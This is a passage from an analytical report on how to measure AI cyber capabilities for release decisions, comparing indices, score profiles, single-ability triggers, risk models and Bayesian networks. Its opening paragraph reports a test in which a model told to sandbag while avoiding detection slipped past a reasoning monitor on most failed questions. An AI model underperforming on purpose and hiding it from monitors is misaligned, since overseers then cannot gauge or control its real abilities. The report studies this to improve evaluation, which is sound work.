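The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra failed, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol failed. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. These tests show that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but they don't show that it did so in the cyber evaluations.

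OpenAI's framework offers two remedies, either finding a way to draw out the model's full ability or acting on a cautious upper bound. OpenAI already uses an upper bound in its biology tests by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On one test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past a threshold of 80%. Testers can see refusals, but when a model sandbags covertly they don't know which failures are deliberate, so the only certain upper bound is 100%.

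### Revisions that move a model across the line

A model's index value can change after a decision has been based on it. In an earlier example, a different estimate of GPT-5's ability lowered a later model's value from 160 to 154. With a cut-off at 155, the later model would fall below it even though the model itself was the same. A revision that raised a model's value above the cut-off could be much more serious if the developer had already released the weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

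Testers often revise their tests because they keep finding faults in them. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 flaws in JavaScript engines, did not identify the causes of crashes well enough, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check the results. It also changed its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard better, which raised scores slightly. Both changes improve the measurement but make older scores less comparable with newer ones.

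Index makers could limit the damage from revisions by freezing a version of the index for decisions and publishing corrections separately. However, the frozen version would keep its saturated tests and gradually become less able to distinguish the most capable models, which matter most. Another option is to trigger safeguards immediately after an upward revision but only conduct a review after a downward one.

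A rule can also account for the margin of error. Suppose a model has an index value of 152 with a 90% interval from 146 to 158, and the cut-off is 155. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 20% chance that the true value is above the cut-off. A rule based on the upper end of the interval would require safeguards here, much as OpenAI acted on Astra in August because it could not rule out Critical. But sparse testing widens the interval, so a weak model with few results could also trigger the rule.

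Training a model to do well on the index's component benchmarks also makes scores less comparable, because it raises the model's score more than its skill in real attacks. In a safety decision, this leads to unnecessary safeguards, which is a less dangerous mistake than missing a capable model. But it would penalise developers whose models do unusually well on familiar tests and weaken confidence in the cut-off. Using new, private tests would reduce the inflation.

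### From index points to harm

The fourth premise depends on a link between the score and what attackers do. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Constructing an index does not make any particular score correspond to harm on that scale.

Small gains in skill can lead to large gains in successful attacks, which is the best argument for a cut-off. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes the attack 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 52% of the time. For an attack with five steps, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 59% to 90%. So the danger from each kind of attack may rise steeply, but at a different level of skill for each.

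A regulator could still set a cut-off by taking a model that experts consider dangerous and requiring safeguards for every model that scores at least as high on the index. This would make later decisions faster, but the cut-off would depend on the original expert judgement and would suit only models with a mix of skills similar to the original model's.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose tracking the cost of carrying out an attack, which is more closely linked to harm. They compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. Their basket contains typical attacks, and for each stage of an attack they ask how much AI reduces the time, effort and knowledge an attacker needs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 12 of the 50 challenges they gave it, and they concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack. A policymaker can understand a tenfold fall in cost without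 further explanation. But cost is much harder to measure than a test score, and Rodriguez and colleagues leave open how much attacks would increase as costs fall.

Premise 3 is the easiest of the four to fix, because index makers control their versions and can publish their margins of error. Premises 1 and 4 are weaker, because they would require an index to reflect how separate skills combine in an attack, and neither an average nor a single fitted ability does this.

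### Profiles and single-ability triggers

A profile reports separate scores without combining them. The results OpenAI and Irregular published for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol give an example:

| Ability | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in JavaScript engines | SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Analysing compiled software | SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Breaking software of the kind that contains AI agents | Sandbox Bench | 4.5% | 45.5% |
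| Carrying out multi-stage attacks | CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection | Irregular's evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |

The average rises from 43.5% to 66.0%, but the profile shows almost no progress in evading detection and a tenfold increase on Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test. The Sandbox Bench result matters far more than the average to a company deciding how to isolate its own models. The evasion result may matter most to a company that relies on its security team to spot intruders.

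A profile doesn't determine the decision, so it leaves reviewers the same discretion as the written thresholds do. Reviewers who want to release a model can emphasise its low scores. The remedy is to decide beforehand which scores require which response.

A single-ability trigger requires action when any one ability reaches a set level. OpenAI's Critical threshold has this form, since meeting either of its two conditions is enough. If the trigger for each skill were 80%, the specialist from the earlier example would reach it and the generalist wouldn't. The specialist's weaknesses in other skills wouldn't offset its strength in exploit development.

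The trigger can miss a model that is fairly good at everything, even though such a model may be the first to complete a whole attack alone. It also produces more false alarms as the number of tests grows. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing each of ten independent triggers by luck, it has about a 40% chance of crossing at least one. Requiring a second test of the same ability before a final decision would reduce that risk, and temporary safeguards could apply until then.

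### Following the steps of an attack

Risk models estimate how an AI's skill changes expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds nine, each for a different kind of attack. Each model calculates yearly harm by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

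Benchmark scores then serve as indicators: experts consider what a model at a given level on Cybench or BountyBench can do, and estimate how access to it would change each quantity. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range for the total harm. The AI models of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single quantity explained the increase in all seven.

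The method treats the two invented models very differently than an index does. Suppose the steps are independent, and at each one an attacker uses either their own skill or the model's, whichever is better. Without help, a novice succeeds at each step 10% of the time, while a skilled group succeeds 80% of the time at every step except exploit development, where it succeeds 30%.

| Attacker | Without AI | With the specialist | With the generalist |
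|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01% | 4% | 13% |
| Skilled group | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The generalist helps novices more and the specialist helps the skilled group more, so an analyst comparing their total harm needs to know how many attackers of each kind there are. Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year and cause $100,000 of damage per success, while skilled groups make 50 attempts and cause $20 million per success. The specialist then adds about $312 million in yearly harm, and the generalist adds $167 million. If novices made 20,000 attempts instead, the generalist would add slightly more harm than the specialist, $413 million compared with $395 million.

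The decision therefore depends on the number of attempts, which no cyber benchmark measures. Experts in the study disagreed much more about such quantities than about the chances of success. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. Cybench also no longer separates the leading models, so risk estimates based on it would be nearly the same for all of them. The calculation still shows which assumptions matter, and a critic can change one and see the effect.

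Jackson and colleagues recommend a Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities and updates their probabilities as new evidence arrives. It can combine benchmark scores with expert tests, incident reports and data about defences. In their case study of phishing, they consider both how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets and the number of attacks, and which countermeasures are available to defenders.

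Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the specialist can break into many hardened systems. An expert team then succeeds against a browser and an operating system. If the analyst expects that result 80% of the time from a model with the ability and 10% of the time from one without it, the probability rises to 77%. A second team then finds no successful attack on a hardened target. If the analyst expects that result 40% of the time with the ability and 90% of the time without it, the probability falls to 60%. The evidence on Astra is similarly mixed. To use this method, the analyst must state how much each test counts.

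The final probability is only as reliable as those estimates. If the analyst had started at 10% instead of 30%, it would be 28%. The calculation also assumes that the two results are independent given whether the model has the ability. If both teams used the same scaffold, the second result would add less information.

The next table applies each method to the specialist. The cut-offs are invented, and the risk model uses the lower number of novice attempts.

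| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Index, cut-off at 55 | 50 | No action |
| Profile | 90% on exploit development, 35–40% elsewhere | Left to reviewers |
| Trigger at 80% for any skill | Exploit development crosses it | Safeguards |
| Risk model, limit of $200 million in added yearly harm | $312 million | Safeguards |
| Bayesian network, limit of 50% | 60% | Safeguards |

For decisions about releasing a model, triggers for a few severe abilities are the most practical choice at present. They need less data than a risk model and leave less to discretion than a profile. Risk models can help decide which abilities should have a trigger. OpenAI already does a simpler, qualitative version of this with three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself, an attack on critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the skill,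 time or money an attacker needs.

### Where an index is enough

An index works well for choosing which models to test further. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using the amount of computation used in training as a first filter, then comparing the model with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially. An index is a convenient way to make that comparison. A mistake at this stage usually wastes only some testing time, so the cut-off can be low enough that few dangerous models fall below it.

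Screening should also identify models that are unusually strong at one skill. A fitted index predicts a score on every component benchmark, so testers can look for results far above the prediction. If the index predicts about 50% on exploit development and a model scores 90%, the gap is a reason for further tests even if its overall index value is ordinary. This works only if the index includes a test of that skill.

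Testers with little time can use the same predictions to pick the most informative tests, those with an expected score near 50%. For a new open-weight model, testers could start with the benchmarks that best separate it from the strongest closed models, then move to expert-led tests if it does well.

An index can also show when an old decision should be reviewed. A government might have restricted a closed model because no open-weight model had similar cyber skills. When an open-weight model approaches the closed model's index value some months later, the restriction may no longer keep those skills from attackers. Before lifting it, the government would need to test whether the open-weight model has the particular ability that led to the restriction.
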